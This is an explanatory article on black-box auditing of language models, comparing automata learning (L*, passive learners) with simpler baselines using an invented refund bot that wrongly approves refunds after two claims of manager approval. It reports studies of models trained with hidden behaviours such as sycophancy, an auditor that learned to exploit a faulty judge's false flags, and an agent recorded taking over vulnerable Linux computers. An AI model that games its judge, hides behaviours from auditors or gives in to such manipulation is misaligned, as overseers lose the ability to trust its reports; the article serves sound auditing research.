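# Comparing black-box audits of language models with simpler baselines

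## What a black-box audit is and what is being compared

A black-box audit of a language model is a search for unwanted behaviour that uses only the model's inputs and outputs. The auditor writes messages, reads the replies and draws conclusions from them. The auditor never sees the model's numerical weights, the hidden instructions its operator gave it, or the text it was trained on. For example, an auditor can check whether a shop's chatbot grants refunds it should refuse, or whether an assistant flatters its users.

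Some black-box audits use simple methods, such as holding many random conversations or asking a second language model to play a difficult customer. Others use elaborate methods, such as automata learning, which builds a map of the target's states from its replies. Elaborate methods take more work to set up and often more messages to run, so it matters whether they find anything a simple one would miss.

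On December 3, 2026, the White House said that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Auditors' access will vary. OpenAI has promised four evaluators access to source code, training data and saved versions of its models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that external evaluators frequently have only black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning added.

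### What query-only access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs for a system, send them and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the inside, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers the whole system, including the weights, and lets the auditor retrain the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access, partly because the method works the same way whatever is inside the system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets the same minimum and would add control over settings such as temperature, which governs how random the replies are.

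The main weakness of a black-box audit is that nobody can test every possible input. The auditor must guess which inputs are worth sending, and Casper and colleagues point out that this guess biases the findings. Failures that need an unusual trigger are easy to miss. Black-box methods differ mostly in how they choose inputs.

The target is the language model under audit, or the whole system built on it. A deployed chatbot combines a model with prompts, policies, tools and filters. In *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress that a change to any of these can break the chatbot. Their testing program, AgentEval, can only start a fresh session or send one message and receive the visible reply. A query is one message together with its reply. An episode is one conversation from a fresh start, made of one or more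 queries. The fresh start matters because a reply can depend on everything earlier in the conversation.

The auditor, which may be a person, a script or another language model, chooses the messages and reports the findings. In Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an open-source auditing tool, a language model receives a short written scenario, talks to the target, follows up promising leads and drops the others. Petri's auditor can also write the target's standing instructions, invent tools for the target to use, and return to an earlier point in a conversation to try a different approach. Black-box methods can therefore give auditors quite different powers, since a customer typing into a shop's chatbot can't do any of these last three things, even though they don't require access to the target's internals.

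The judge decides whether a reply shows the behaviour the auditor is looking for. AgentEval's judge is a language model that reads the conversation and returns pass, fail or inconclusive. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured how often a judge was wrong in *PROBE*, where they trained small language models to audit a flight-booking agent that had to follow 20 policies. Program code checked 16 of the policies, and a language model helped to judge the other four. When two of the researchers labelled 208 cases from those four, they agreed with each other almost perfectly, but the judge matched them only 39.6% of the time. One policy required the agent to ask for confirmation before changing a booking, and none of the violations of it that the judge flagged in this sample were real. One of the trained auditors learned to exploit this error. Its flags on that policy rose from 133 to 302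 during training, and fixed rules confirmed none of them. Rescoring everything with fixed rules lowered the best result from 60% of the policies to 55% and left the ranking of the auditors unchanged.

A judge may also see more than the auditor does. In one PROBE conversation, the auditor asked for a flight without giving a departure city. The agent correctly asked for the city, but it had already run a search without one, which broke a rule. The judge could read the log of tool calls and counted a violation, while the auditor saw only the agent's question. Lin and colleagues note that no black-box method can detect a fault that never appears in the text.

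### A small example: the refund bot

An invented refund bot illustrates these terms. A shop allows its bot to grant refunds up to a limit and tells it to refuse anything larger. But a customer who keeps claiming that a manager approved a larger refund can eventually get one. Customers send three kinds of message: R asks for a refund above the limit, M claims that a manager approved it, and S is any other message. The bot is in one of three states, 0, 1 or 2, and every episode begins in state 0.

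| State before the message | M (claims approval) | S (other talk) | R (asks for the refund) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | moves to 1 | stays in 0 | stays in 0, refuses |
| 1 | moves to 2 | returns to 0 | stays in 1, refuses |
| 2 | stays in 2 | returns to 0 | stays in 2, **wrongly approves** |

The bot gives the same neutral reply to M and S in every state, so the auditor can learn about the state only from its answer to R.

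The shortest violating episode is M, M, R, because the bot starts in state 0, approves R only in state 2, and moves up one state only when it receives M. With three kinds of message, there are 27 possible three-query episodes, and only M, M, R exposes the flaw. An auditor that sends R alone, or M and then R, sees a correct refusal and may conclude that the bot is sound. AgentEval targets faults of this type, which Lin and colleagues call state-dependent. These faults cause a failure only after the conversation reaches a particular state.

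In a real target, each letter would stand for countless phrasings, and a language model may answer the same message differently at different times. The bot is useful because its full behaviour fits in a table, so anyone can check what an auditor has found and missed.

### Three products of an audit

The minimum result an audit can deliver is one example of a violation. For the refund bot, a single transcript of M, M, R with the approval at the end is enough. It proves that the flaw exists and gives an engineer something to reproduce, but it doesn't show how common the flaw is. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between red teaming, which looks for failures, and auditing in a stricter sense, which estimates a defined property of the system.

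A list of distinct violations needs a rule for when two violations count as the same. The episodes (M, M, R), (M, M, M, R) and (M, R, M, R) all end in a wrong approval caused by the same flaw, so an auditor that reports them as three findings inflates its list. PROBE counts each of the booking agent's 20 policies once, however often the agent breaks it. Researchers often score a list with F1, which combines the share of reported cases that are real with the share of real cases that the auditor reported.

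Comparing lists of tests takes more care, because a test can examine the right behaviour and find no violation. *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor to AgentEval and compares the two on how many boundaries they cover. A boundary is a line that a policy draws between requests the target must treat differently. It counts as covered once a valid test checks the target's behaviour on one side of it, whether or not the target misbehaves. A high count is therefore evidence of a thorough search, even if the tests found no violations.

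The most demanding product is a model that predicts when the target will break a rule. For the refund bot, this is the table above, or the equivalent statement that the bot wrongly approves R if the customer has sent at least two Ms since the last S, or since the start if there has been no S. An engineer can use it to predict what the bot will do in conversations that nobody has tried. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), for example, builds small state machines from recorded runs of language-model agents. These machines predict an agent's next step and whether a run will fail, and a monitor can use them to stop a run early.

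Some audits have a looser aim, which is to describe the target's behaviour in words. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 targets, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring too readily to users or secretly favouring one country. The auditor succeeded if any of its ten guesses correctly named the behaviour. A correct name is a rough predictive model, because from it the reader can expect a certain sort of conduct but can't tell which message will bring it out.

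### Why a comparison has to name its product

Suppose one tester sends the refund bot M, M, R in every episode. Every episode then contains a violation, so no other tester can produce examples in a larger share of its episodes. The tester's list of flaws is also complete, because the bot has only one. But its transcripts are a poor basis for predicting what the bot will do, because they fit the bot's real rule and fit equally well with a bot that gives in after a single M or one that approves whatever comes third.

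To work out the bot's actual rule, the tester needs episodes that end in refusals. The bot refuses after M, R, which shows that one claim is not enough. It also refuses after M, M, S, R, which shows that other talk lowers its state. To learn whether S returns the bot to 0 or lowers it by only one step, the tester can send M, M, S, M, R. If S lowered it by one step, the bot would be in state 2 again and would approve the request. It refuses, so S returns it to 0. If the score is violations per episode, all three probes count as failures, and a tester that uses its queries on them will score lower than one that only repeats M, M, R.

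Published results also show that an auditor can draw more violations without exposing more policies. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, one trained auditor drew 1,914 flagged violations per 100 episodes and exposed 11 of the 20 policies, while another drew only 836 and exposed 12. A difference of one policy is small for a single test of 50 episodes, and the flags came from the faulty judge, so the rescored results are stronger evidence. In those results, the auditor with the most violations had been rewarded in training for variety in general, but not for reaching new policies. It exposed 35% of the policies, the same share as a larger model with a plain prompt and no training.

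Finding one violation can also take far fewer queries than learning a full model. *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) tests a method on simulated network protocols and industrial controllers. The method builds a model of the system step by step and checks each provisional version against the rules. Where the complete model could be learned, the method found a violation using, on average, 3.4% of the queries needed to learn that model. For one system with 3,966 states, provisional models averaging 29 states were enough to show that it broke 5 of its 17 rules. The systems in this study always answer the same input in the same way, so the percentages may not carry over to chatbots.

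An audit can also estimate a single summary figure accurately before it has a good predictor of the model's outputs. Hartmann and colleagues estimated how much worse a hate-speech detector performs for one social group than for another. Their method came within 0.02 of the true gap after 144 queries on average, compared with 5,956 for random sampling balanced across groups. The stand-in model inside their method needed about 500 to 750 queries to imitate the detector reliably.

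The comparison between AdaT² and AgentEval shows why boundary coverage can't replace fault detection as a measure, even when the same tester does better on both. AdaT² covered at least as many boundaries as AgentEval in each of the four domains Lin and colleagues tried. They then planted eight faults in an airline agent and eight in a retail agent. AdaT² caught all eight in the airline agent but only four in the retail agent, while AgentEval caught five and two, respectively. AgentEval also had fewer than a third as many tests, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from better tests and how much from more tests.

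Making an auditor more elaborate does not reliably help either. In Sheshadri and colleagues' study, an auditor using ordinary chat alone named the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of its runs. The figure fell to 30.9% when the auditor also had access to 50 conversations that Petri had already held with the target. It rose to 58.0% when a helper model instead wrote many varied openings for the target to continue. In which cases has anyone shown that an elaborate auditor beats a simple one, for a stated product, on the same targets and at the same cost?

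## How automata learning audits a language model

Automata learning tries to build a state machine that predicts the target's behavior, which is the most demanding product of an audit. In active automata learning, a program called the learner chooses what to send to the target, while in passive automata learning it works from recorded conversations. Engineers have applied active learning to network protocols, smart cards and the version-control program Git, as Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026) recount in *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning*. Language models are harder to learn than these systems.

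### Mealy machines

A Mealy machine is a finite state machine whose output for each input depends on its current state. *Output-decomposed Learning of Mealy Machines* (Koenders and Moerman, 2024) defines it by finite sets of states, inputs and outputs, an initial state, a transition function δ and an output function λ. For a state q and an input x, δ(q, x) is the next state and λ(q, x) is the output.

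The refund bot is a Mealy machine whose outputs are a neutral reply, a refusal and an approval. For example, δ(1, M) = 2 means that a second claim of approval moves the bot from state 1 to state 2, and λ(2, R) is the wrongful approval.

The learner can't observe the model's state, so it can tell two states apart only by finding an input sequence that produces different replies from them. The model refuses R in both state 0 and state 1, so separating them requires a longer sequence such as M, R, which ends in a refusal from state 0 and an approval from state 1.

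### The L* algorithm

Dana Angluin published L*, the classic algorithm for active automata learning, in 1987. It uses two kinds of query. A membership query gets the target's response to one input sequence, which for a chatbot means running one episode and reading the replies. An equivalence query checks whether the learned machine matches the target, and returns either yes or a counterexample, which is an input sequence on which the two differ.

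The learner keeps its results in an observation table. Each row belongs to a prefix, a sequence that opens an episode, and each column to a suffix, a sequence that follows it. Each cell holds the target's replies to the suffix. If two prefixes have different rows, they led the target to different states. Two prefixes with equal rows may also have led to different states, because a suffix missing from the table might separate them.

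The upper part of the table starts with only the empty prefix. The lower part contains every prefix formed by adding one input to a prefix in the upper part.

1. The learner runs the episodes it needs to fill every cell.
2. It checks that the table is closed, meaning that every row in the lower part also appears in the upper part. A row that doesn't is a new state, so the learner moves its prefix to the upper part and goes back to step 1.
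3. It checks that the table is consistent. If two upper prefixes have equal rows, then extending both by the same input must again give equal rows. If it doesn't, the two prefixes lead to different states, and the learner adds a suffix that exposes the difference and goes back to step 1.
4. It builds a hypothesis, which is a machine with one state for each distinct row in the upper part. The extended prefixes in the lower part supply the transitions.
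5. It asks an equivalence query. If a counterexample comes back, the learner uses it to enlarge the table and returns to step 1. Otherwise it stops.

A learner can find some machines' states quickly. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) gives the example of a machine that accepts strings with an even number of a's and b's. The machine accepts the empty string and rejects the string a, so the first table isn't closed, and the learner finds a second state before it asks any equivalence queries. The refund bot's states take longer to find.

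### L* on the refund bot

Suppose the learner begins with the three single-input suffixes M, S and R, as in Koenders and Moerman's version of L*. Nine two-message episodes, from M, M to R, R, fill the first table. In all of them, the bot gives the neutral reply to M and S and refuses R. The rows for the empty prefix, M, S and R are therefore identical. The table is closed and consistent, and the first hypothesis has one state, in which the bot always refuses R.

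This hypothesis is wrong, but it fits every reply the learner has seen. The table has no cells left to fill, so only the equivalence query can produce a counterexample. The shortest one is M, M, R.

After finding the counterexample M, M, R, the learner updates the table mechanically. In Koenders and Moerman's version, it adds suffixes of the counterexample as columns until the hypothesis handles the counterexample correctly. R is already a column, so the learner adds M, R. The prefix M now has a different row from the empty prefix, so the table is no longer closed. The learner moves M to the upper part, tries its extensions and finds another new row at M, M. The table below shows the result without the columns for M and S, which contain only neutral replies.

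| Prefixes | Reply to R | Last reply to M, R | State of the bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty; S; R; M, S; M, M, S | refuses | refuses | 0 |
| M; M, R | refuses | approves | 1 |
| M, M; M, M, M; M, M, R | approves | approves | 2 |

The second hypothesis has three states and the same transitions as the bot. For instance, the prefix M, M, S has the same row as the empty prefix, so other talk returns the bot from state 2 to state 0. Filling the enlarged table takes 18 more episodes if the learner reuses every reply it has already seen.

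Angluin's original version finds the same suffix through the consistency check. It adds the counterexample's prefixes to the upper part of the table. The empty prefix and M then have equal rows, but adding M to each gives prefixes with different rows, because the bot refuses R after M and approves it after M, M. The learner resolves the inconsistency by adding the suffix M, R.

In the refund bot audit, testing found the flaw and the learner explained it. The first violation came from the routine that answers the equivalence query, which in practice is some kind of testing. If that routine sends random sequences, then a random tester found the flaw, and it could have run without the learner. From one counterexample, the learner inferred that it takes two claims to trigger the violation and that other messages cancel both.

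The division of labour depends on the starting suffixes. A learner that began with all nine two-message suffixes would have run M, M, R while filling its first table. But that table contains all 27 three-message episodes, so the learner would have found the flaw by exhaustive search.

### What stands in for an equivalence query

Nobody can answer an equivalence query about a deployed chatbot, because no one has a correct state machine to compare the hypothesis with, so the learner has to test the hypothesis instead. Kruger and colleagues note that this testing usually takes most of the interactions with the system, and that no finite set of tests can prove the hypothesis correct. For any such set, some other machine gives the same replies on every test.

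One remedy is to assume a limit on how many more states the target has than the hypothesis. A test suite is k-complete if it exposes every wrong hypothesis whenever the target has at most k extra states. For the one-state hypothesis about the refund bot, the nine two-message episodes are already 1-complete, but the bot has two extra states, and its replies match the hypothesis in all nine. A 2-complete suite needs all 27 three-message episodes, and each further state the auditor allows for triples the number. With thirty input symbols instead of three, a 2-complete suite would need 27,000 episodes.

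The other remedy is random sampling. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) proposed it as a practical substitute for equivalence queries when the source of information can't answer them reliably. The learner draws sequences at random, runs them on the target and compares the replies with the hypothesis. Any disagreement is a counterexample. If there is none, the learner accepts the hypothesis.

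The usual number of sequences for the i-th equivalence query is

n(i) = (1/e)(ln(1/d) + i ln 2)

where e is the tolerated error and d is the tolerated probability of failure. da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, use this formula to learn from transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models.

If the hypothesis is wrong on more than a share e of the sequences that the sampler draws, the probability that one random sequence reveals no error is below 1 − e. The probability that n independent sequences all reveal none is below (1 − e)^n, which is at most exp(−en). Substituting n(i) for n turns this last bound into d/2^i for the i-th query. Over all queries, the bounds d/2 + d/4 + d/8 and so on add up to at most d. The formula includes the term i ln 2 because every extra test is another chance to accept a wrong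 hypothesis.

With e and d both at 0.05, the first three equivalence queries take up to 74, 88 and 102 episodes. For the refund bot, the first test can stop as soon as M, M, R comes up. The second runs all 88 episodes because the three-state hypothesis is right, so there is no counterexample to find. Filling the tables took only 27 episodes.

The guarantee allows the learner to accept a hypothesis that misses the bot's only flaw. Suppose the sampler chooses uniformly among the 27 three-message episodes. The one-state hypothesis, "the bot always refuses", is wrong about only one of them, M, M, R. That is an error of 3.7%, which is within the tolerated 5%. The test would find M, M, R about 94% of the time, but the guarantee does not require it to.

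The guarantee also holds only for the distribution that the learner samples from. If the sampler imitated ordinary customers, and one episode in a thousand contained two claims followed by a request, 74 episodes would miss the flaw about 93% of the time. To catch a failure that rare, an auditor would have to set e at 0.001, and the first test would then take 3,689 episodes. Even then, the guarantee would not cover a customer trying to get an undeserved refund, because such a customer follows neither distribution.

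*Bridging the Gap* (Busi, Focardi and Luccio, 2024) applies this approach to Sancus, a security design for small embedded processors, learning Mealy machines with e and d both set to 0.01. The learned machines exposed attacks that nobody had documented, as well as all but one of the mismatches between design and implementation that earlier researchers had found by hand. The paper's theorem assumes that the system behaves like a Mealy machine and that the sampler follows the distribution for which the auditor wants the guarantee. A simulated processor meets the first assumption far better than a chatbot does.

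Another problem with the choice of distribution is that nearly every string sampled from a language model is one the model allows, so the learner rarely sees what the model rules out. *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade, 2026) addresses this with a variant of L* that gets more information from each sample. For every prefix of a string, the learner records whether the model could stop there and which symbols it could generate next. The learner can also make a generative query, in which the model continues a given prefix.

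If the model allows a next symbol that the hypothesis forbids, the learner has the model finish the string from that point. The model can generate the resulting string but the hypothesis rejects it, so it is an ordinary counterexample for L*. On one task with nested brackets, the variant recovered the correct machine from about ten samples, while L* with plain yes-or-no labels failed even with a thousand. The model allowed about 99.5% of the sampled strings in this comparison.

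The guarantee again covers the model's own distribution. This is useful for predicting what a model will write unprompted, but less so for predicting how a chatbot will respond to a determined customer. The method also requires the set of next symbols the model might produce. Auditors normally get this from next-word probabilities, which count as grey-box access under the earlier definitions.

### From text to symbols

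L* needs a small, fixed set of inputs and outputs. If it treated every possible customer message as its own symbol, it would never finish its first table. *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (2026) reports that L#, a modern successor of L*, needs on the order of k·n² + n·log m queries, where k is the number of input symbols, n the number of states and m the length of the longest counterexample. Doubling the number of symbols roughly doubles the main term, and doubling the number of states quadruples it.

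An auditor therefore needs an abstraction, a mapping between free text and a short list of symbols. To send M, the auditor must write a message in which a customer claims a manager's approval. To record the answer, the auditor needs a way to classify the reply as neutral, a refusal or an approval. Busi and colleagues could write such a mapping by hand because they knew they were looking for timing leaks and could reduce the processor's behaviour to events such as the number of cycles before control returns to the attacker.

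The choice of symbols can make the target look faulty when it isn't. Suppose the refund bot yields to "my manager approved this" but ignores "head office approved this", and the auditor uses the symbol M for both. The sequence M, M, R will then end in an approval in some runs and a refusal in others, which the learner can't distinguish from randomness. Splitting M into two symbols fixes this but makes the table larger.

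An abstraction can also hide violations entirely. Da Silva and Yovine studied an earlier method for learning languages with nested brackets, which records ill-formed strings as "rejected" in its table without sending them to the target. When they sent these strings to a transformer trained on balanced brackets, the learned machine grew from 2 states to as many as 53, because the network accepted strings that no correct bracket checker would. An auditor who leaves out absurd or malformed messages to keep the table small risks missing violations in the same way.

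In recent work on language-model agents, a second language model often translates the agent's conversations into abstract labels. Lin and colleagues use one to build the workflow graph that guides AgentEval's tests. AgentEval first holds 12 exploratory conversations with the agent, each of at most six turns, or 16 longer ones for a more complicated banking agent. From all of these conversations, the second model writes a shared vocabulary of activities, then labels each turn with an activity of the agent and an action of the user. For example, three differently worded requests for a booking code get the same label. A program then draws an edge from each activity to any that directly followed it, and labels the edge with the user's action in between. One graph of an airline agent had 46 activities and 54 transitions.

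AgentEval is closer to passive learning than to L*, because it builds the graph once and never tests it with an equivalence query. The graph also keeps little of the conversation's history. For the refund bot, it would show that R after a neutral reply can lead to either a refusal or an approval. It would not show that the number of Ms decides which, unless the language model happened to give the reply to a second claim its own label. AgentEval's tests partly make up for this by replaying the observed route to an activity before they change anything.

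*Automata from Agent Traces* uses a similar construction. It merges all points in the recorded runs that follow the same activity, so the number of states is always the number of activity symbols plus one. The machines for its twelve datasets have 7 to 43 states. The chosen vocabulary determines these counts, so they don't measure how complicated the agents are. A machine of this type can't represent "two claims in a row" if both claims carry the same symbol.

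In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) preserve more of the history. They recorded an agent that tries to take over vulnerable Linux computers, with 20 runs on each of 12 machines. A language model proposed categories for the agent's commands and the computer's responses, merged categories that meant the same thing, and then labelled every run. The learning algorithm, Alergia, arranges the labelled runs in a tree and merges points whose continuations look statistically alike. Two points that follow the same activity can therefore stay separate if different things tend to happen next. With enough recordings, Alergia could distinguish one claim from two.

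The result is a Markov chain, a state machine with a probability on each transition. In one scenario, the chain showed that after the agent discovered it could run any command as administrator, it took over the computer immediately in only 30% of cases and otherwise kept exploring first. To test whether the chains contained usable knowledge, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had a program follow them step by step and suggest the next action to a much smaller language model. The smaller model's successes rose from 1 in 60 runs to 23 in 60.

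However, twenty runs are few for an audit. An agent that fails one time in ten would succeed in all 20 runs about 12% of the time, and the chain would then contain no failure. Passive learning can't test a path that is missing from the recordings. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues list long runs, changing tasks and other kinds of agent as open problems.

### Random replies and persistent errors

L* requires the same input sequence to always get the same replies. A language model usually picks each word at random from a set of likely ones, so the refund bot might approve M, M, R once and refuse it the next time. A single such change can create a difference between two rows that should be identical, and the learner then adds a state that the bot doesn't have.

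Running each episode several times and taking the majority reply can hide the flaw the auditor is looking for. If the bot approves M, M, R in 30% of runs, a majority vote over five runs records a refusal about 84% of the time. Recording whether the bot ever approves works better, because five runs would then show the flaw about 83% of the time. A Markov chain needs neither rule because it stores the probability itself, but estimating a small probability takes many more runs.

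Repeating a question doesn't help when the error lies in the labelling and stays the same each time. Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2026), in *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*, call this a persistent error. They asked GPT-4o-mini 30 times whether each of a set of binary numbers was divisible by three, and for several numbers it was wrong more than half the time. The more often a learner asks such a question, the more likely the majority vote is to be wrong.

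To decide whether two prefixes lead to the same state, the CAPAL algorithm compares their labels over many suffixes and counts disagreements, rather than relying on single cells of the table. If each label is wrong with probability η, two prefixes in the same state will still disagree on a share 2η(1 − η) of the suffixes, because they disagree when exactly one of the two labels is wrong. For η = 5%, this share is 9.5%. CAPAL treats the states as different only if the disagreement exceeds this level by a margin that depends on the number of suffixes.

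Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o answer membership queries about machines described to it in plain language. With their best step-by-step prompt, 4.7% of the answers were wrong. CAPAL learned 82% of the machines exactly, L* learned 54%, and an older error-tolerant algorithm learned 71%. Chen and colleagues describe a collection of 200 machines, but every accuracy in this comparison is a multiple of 1/28, which suggests that they used only 28 of them here. If so, CAPAL learned three more machines than the older algorithm.

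In CAPAL's experiments, the language model was the teacher, answering questions about a rule that somebody else had fixed. An auditor who uses CAPAL with a language model as the target wants to learn the model's own consistent mistakes and filter out errors from the judge or the abstraction, such as the false alarms about booking confirmations in PROBE.

CAPAL's proof also requires a perfect equivalence oracle, which returns a correct counterexample whenever the hypothesis is wrong. CAPAL held up fairly well in a simulation where the oracle missed up to 10% of wrong hypotheses, with accuracy mostly between 80% and 95%. But an auditor who can only sample may miss a rare flaw much more often than that. Counterexamples also matter more when the learner tolerates noise. In the refund bot, states 0 and 1 give different final replies to only three of the 39 suffixes of one to three messages: M,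 R; M, R, R; and R, M, R. That is under 8%, less than the disagreement that 5% noise produces between identical states. A test like CAPAL's could easily merge the two states, and they would stay merged without a counterexample.

### Targets that no small machine describes

Finite state machines can't represent every behaviour. For example, a refund bot might approve R whenever the customer has made more claims than other remarks since the start. To predict its replies, a machine has to store the difference between the two counts, which can grow without limit, so no finite number of states is enough. Nested structure causes the same difficulty, which is why da Silva and Yovine learn automata that read trees instead of plain sequences.

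Small machines describe some neural networks much better than others. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023), in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, describe their winning entry in TAYSIR, a 2023 competition to extract simple models from neural networks trained on sequences. Using L* and a related algorithm, they found machines of 2 to 9 states for five of the networks that gave yes-or-no answers. For another, a machine with 200 states was wrong on 0.12% of the competition's hidden test sequences, and one with 7,708 states was wrong on 0.075%. They found no structure in one network, and the learner would have kept adding states indefinitely.

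The competition also showed how much the size of the learned machine depends on the testing. The machine learned from one network had 8 states and a perfect score, but a stronger test routine found 10 states. An 18-state machine for a different network was wrong on only 0.0002% of the hidden sequences, but a stronger routine still found many counterexamples. Muškardin and colleagues suspected that the network had learned a simple rule imperfectly and departed from it on unusual inputs. An auditor would be particularly interested in those inputs, and could learn little about them from a low error rate on typical ones.

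Bhattamishra and colleagues saw the same pattern three years later. They trained small transformers on eleven artificial languages whose correct machines have 2 to 86 states. The learner usually extracted the correct machine from well-trained models. The machines for poorly trained models tended to have thousands of states, and the learner found about a thousand of them before it became too slow. Closing the table also takes longer when there are more possible symbols, and Bhattamishra and colleagues say the large vocabularies of ordinary language models are an obstacle to using the method on them.

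A machine with too many states can still be useful in an audit, because the extra states show where the target departs from its rule. One of the eleven languages, parity, contains the strings with an odd number of 1s, and its correct machine has two states. The learner extracted a larger machine from an imperfectly trained model. Bhattamishra and colleagues then combined this machine with the correct one and searched for strings on which the two disagreed. They found strings that the model handles wrongly, although everything it had written in their samples was correct. The search needs a correct machine, so a shop that has only a written refund policy would first have to turn that policy into one.

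## The simpler testers and what makes a baseline fair

Automata learning has several parts, and any of them could explain a good result. A person designs the abstraction, a program chooses the queries, and an algorithm turns the replies into a machine that predicts new replies. A baseline is a simpler tester that works under the same conditions but lacks at least one of these parts. If the full method beats the baseline, the missing parts probably helped, and if the two tie, the auditor may not need those parts.

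### From a constant answer to random episodes

The table lists seven baselines, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Tester | What it does | What a win over it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Constant answer | Gives the same verdict on every case and sends no queries | The method learned something from the target |
| Fixed prompt suite | Sends the same prepared messages to every target | Adapting the messages to the target helps |
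| Uniform random episodes | Draws each message at random from the list of symbols | Choosing messages with a purpose helps |
| Stratified sampling | Draws at random, with a set share for each category of episode | The gain isn't just from covering every category |
| Passive learner on random episodes | Builds a state machine from randomly chosen conversations | Choosing the queries helps the learning |
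| Plainly prompted auditor model | Gives a language model the task in ordinary words | The added machinery improves on the model's own ability |
| Script written for the flaw | Searches for one known type of flaw | The method finds cases that a specialised search misses |

A constant answer can look impressive when violations are rare. L*'s first hypothesis, that the refund bot always refuses, is right for 26 of the 27 three-message episodes, but anyone could have guessed it without contacting the bot.

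Other trivial signals can match or beat an elaborate one. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) tests a way of auditing agents with confidence values from a stand-in model. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, these values separated successes from failures no better than chance, and the length of the agent's run separated them better. Agents that saw the values as they worked still did better than agents that saw none. But showing agents random numbers improved their results by 0.132, and the real values differed from that by only 0.005. Without the random-number comparison, the improvement would have looked like evidence for the method.

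How well a fixed prompt suite works depends on its author's guesses about what to test. For the refund bot, a suite of short episodes is useless unless it includes M, M, R. The order in the table is rough because a suite written by someone who knows the target well can easily beat random testing.

Random testing is surprisingly strong on the refund bot. Suppose a tester sends five messages per episode and picks each one from M, S and R with equal probability. There are 3⁵ = 243 such episodes. To count those with a wrongful approval, it is easier to count the ones without. Let a, b and c be the numbers of violation-free episodes that leave the bot in states 0, 1 and 2. One more message changes them as follows:

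- a becomes 2a + b + c, because S and R both keep the bot in state 0, and S returns it there from states 1 and 2.
- b becomes a + b, because M moves the bot from state 0 to state 1, and R keeps it in state 1.
- c becomes b + c, because M moves the bot from state 1 to state 2 or keeps it in state 2. An R in state 2 is the violation, so it drops out of the count.

| Messages | a | b | c | Episodes without a violation | Episodes with one |
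|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 14 | 8 | 4 | 26 | 1 |
| 4 | 40 | 22 | 12 | 74 | 7 |
| 5 | 114 | 62 | 34 | 210 | 33 |

So 33 of the 243 episodes, or 13.6%, contain the violation. On average, the tester finds its first violation after about seven episodes, and it has a 95% chance of finding at least one within 21, so finding a first example of this flaw doesn't require automata learning.

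Stratified sampling ensures that rare kinds of episode get enough tests. An auditor who imitates ordinary customers can reserve a share of episodes for claims of a manager's approval, which would otherwise be rare. Hartmann and colleagues used this kind of baseline, balancing random samples across social groups. But the categories have to match what triggers the flaw. If the auditor gives equal shares of five-message episodes to each number of claims from zero to five, the proportion of episodes with a wrongful approval rises only from 13.6% to 14.0%, because the flaw also depends on the order of the messages.

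### Why the passive learner is the key control

L* may beat a random tester at predicting replies simply because L* builds a state machine that predicts them, while the random tester only produces transcripts. A fairer baseline is a passive learner that receives as many random episodes as L* ran. It uses the same symbols and also builds a state machine, but it doesn't choose its episodes. If L* still predicts better, its choice of queries is the most likely reason. The control isn't perfect, because passive algorithms have their own rules for merging states, which could also affect the result.

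The choice of queries matters for the refund bot. Of the 243 five-message episodes, only M, M, S, M, R reveals whether other talk returns the bot to state 0 or lowers its state by one step. A passive learner has no evidence for preferring the right machine until it sees that episode.

A tester sending random five-message episodes waits 243 episodes on average to see this one, and needs 727 for a 95% chance of seeing it. L* sends it as part of filling in its table. After the first counterexample, the table includes the prefix M, M, S and the suffix M, R, and L* fills the cell where they meet by sending M, M, S, M, R. A learner is therefore useful for working out the bot's rule, even though random testing finds the first violation almost at once.

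In the theory of passive learning, a characteristic sample is data that contains what a particular algorithm needs to identify its target (*Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras*, 2026).

Passive learning also has practical advantages. *Active vs. Passive* (2022), which compares the two approaches on network protocols, grew partly out of work on Bluetooth devices in which live interaction had become a bottleneck. *Uses of Active and Passive Learning in Stateful Fuzzing* (2024) considers recordings made by a fuzzer, a program that bombards a system with unusual messages. From these recordings, a passive learner can get a good approximation of the system much faster than an active learner could. Its model may also be more detailed, because a fuzzer sends malformed messages that an active learner's fixed list of symbols would leave out. These advantages depend on how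 good the fuzzer is, so an auditor who compares L* with a passive learner should say where the recordings came from.

### Baselines that know more

Many elaborate auditors have a language model inside them, so a natural baseline is to give the same model the task in plain words. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) includes a game in which an agent must probe an unfamiliar state machine and predict its outputs. With the model Kimi K3, a basic agent and two more elaborate ones all reached the top score of 100 within five attempts, but the basic agent averaged 54.5 over its attempts, while the other two averaged 79.7 and 90.0. The added components made success more reliable, which the best scores alone would not show. The task closely resembles learning the refund bot's table, although the machine in the game is not a language model.

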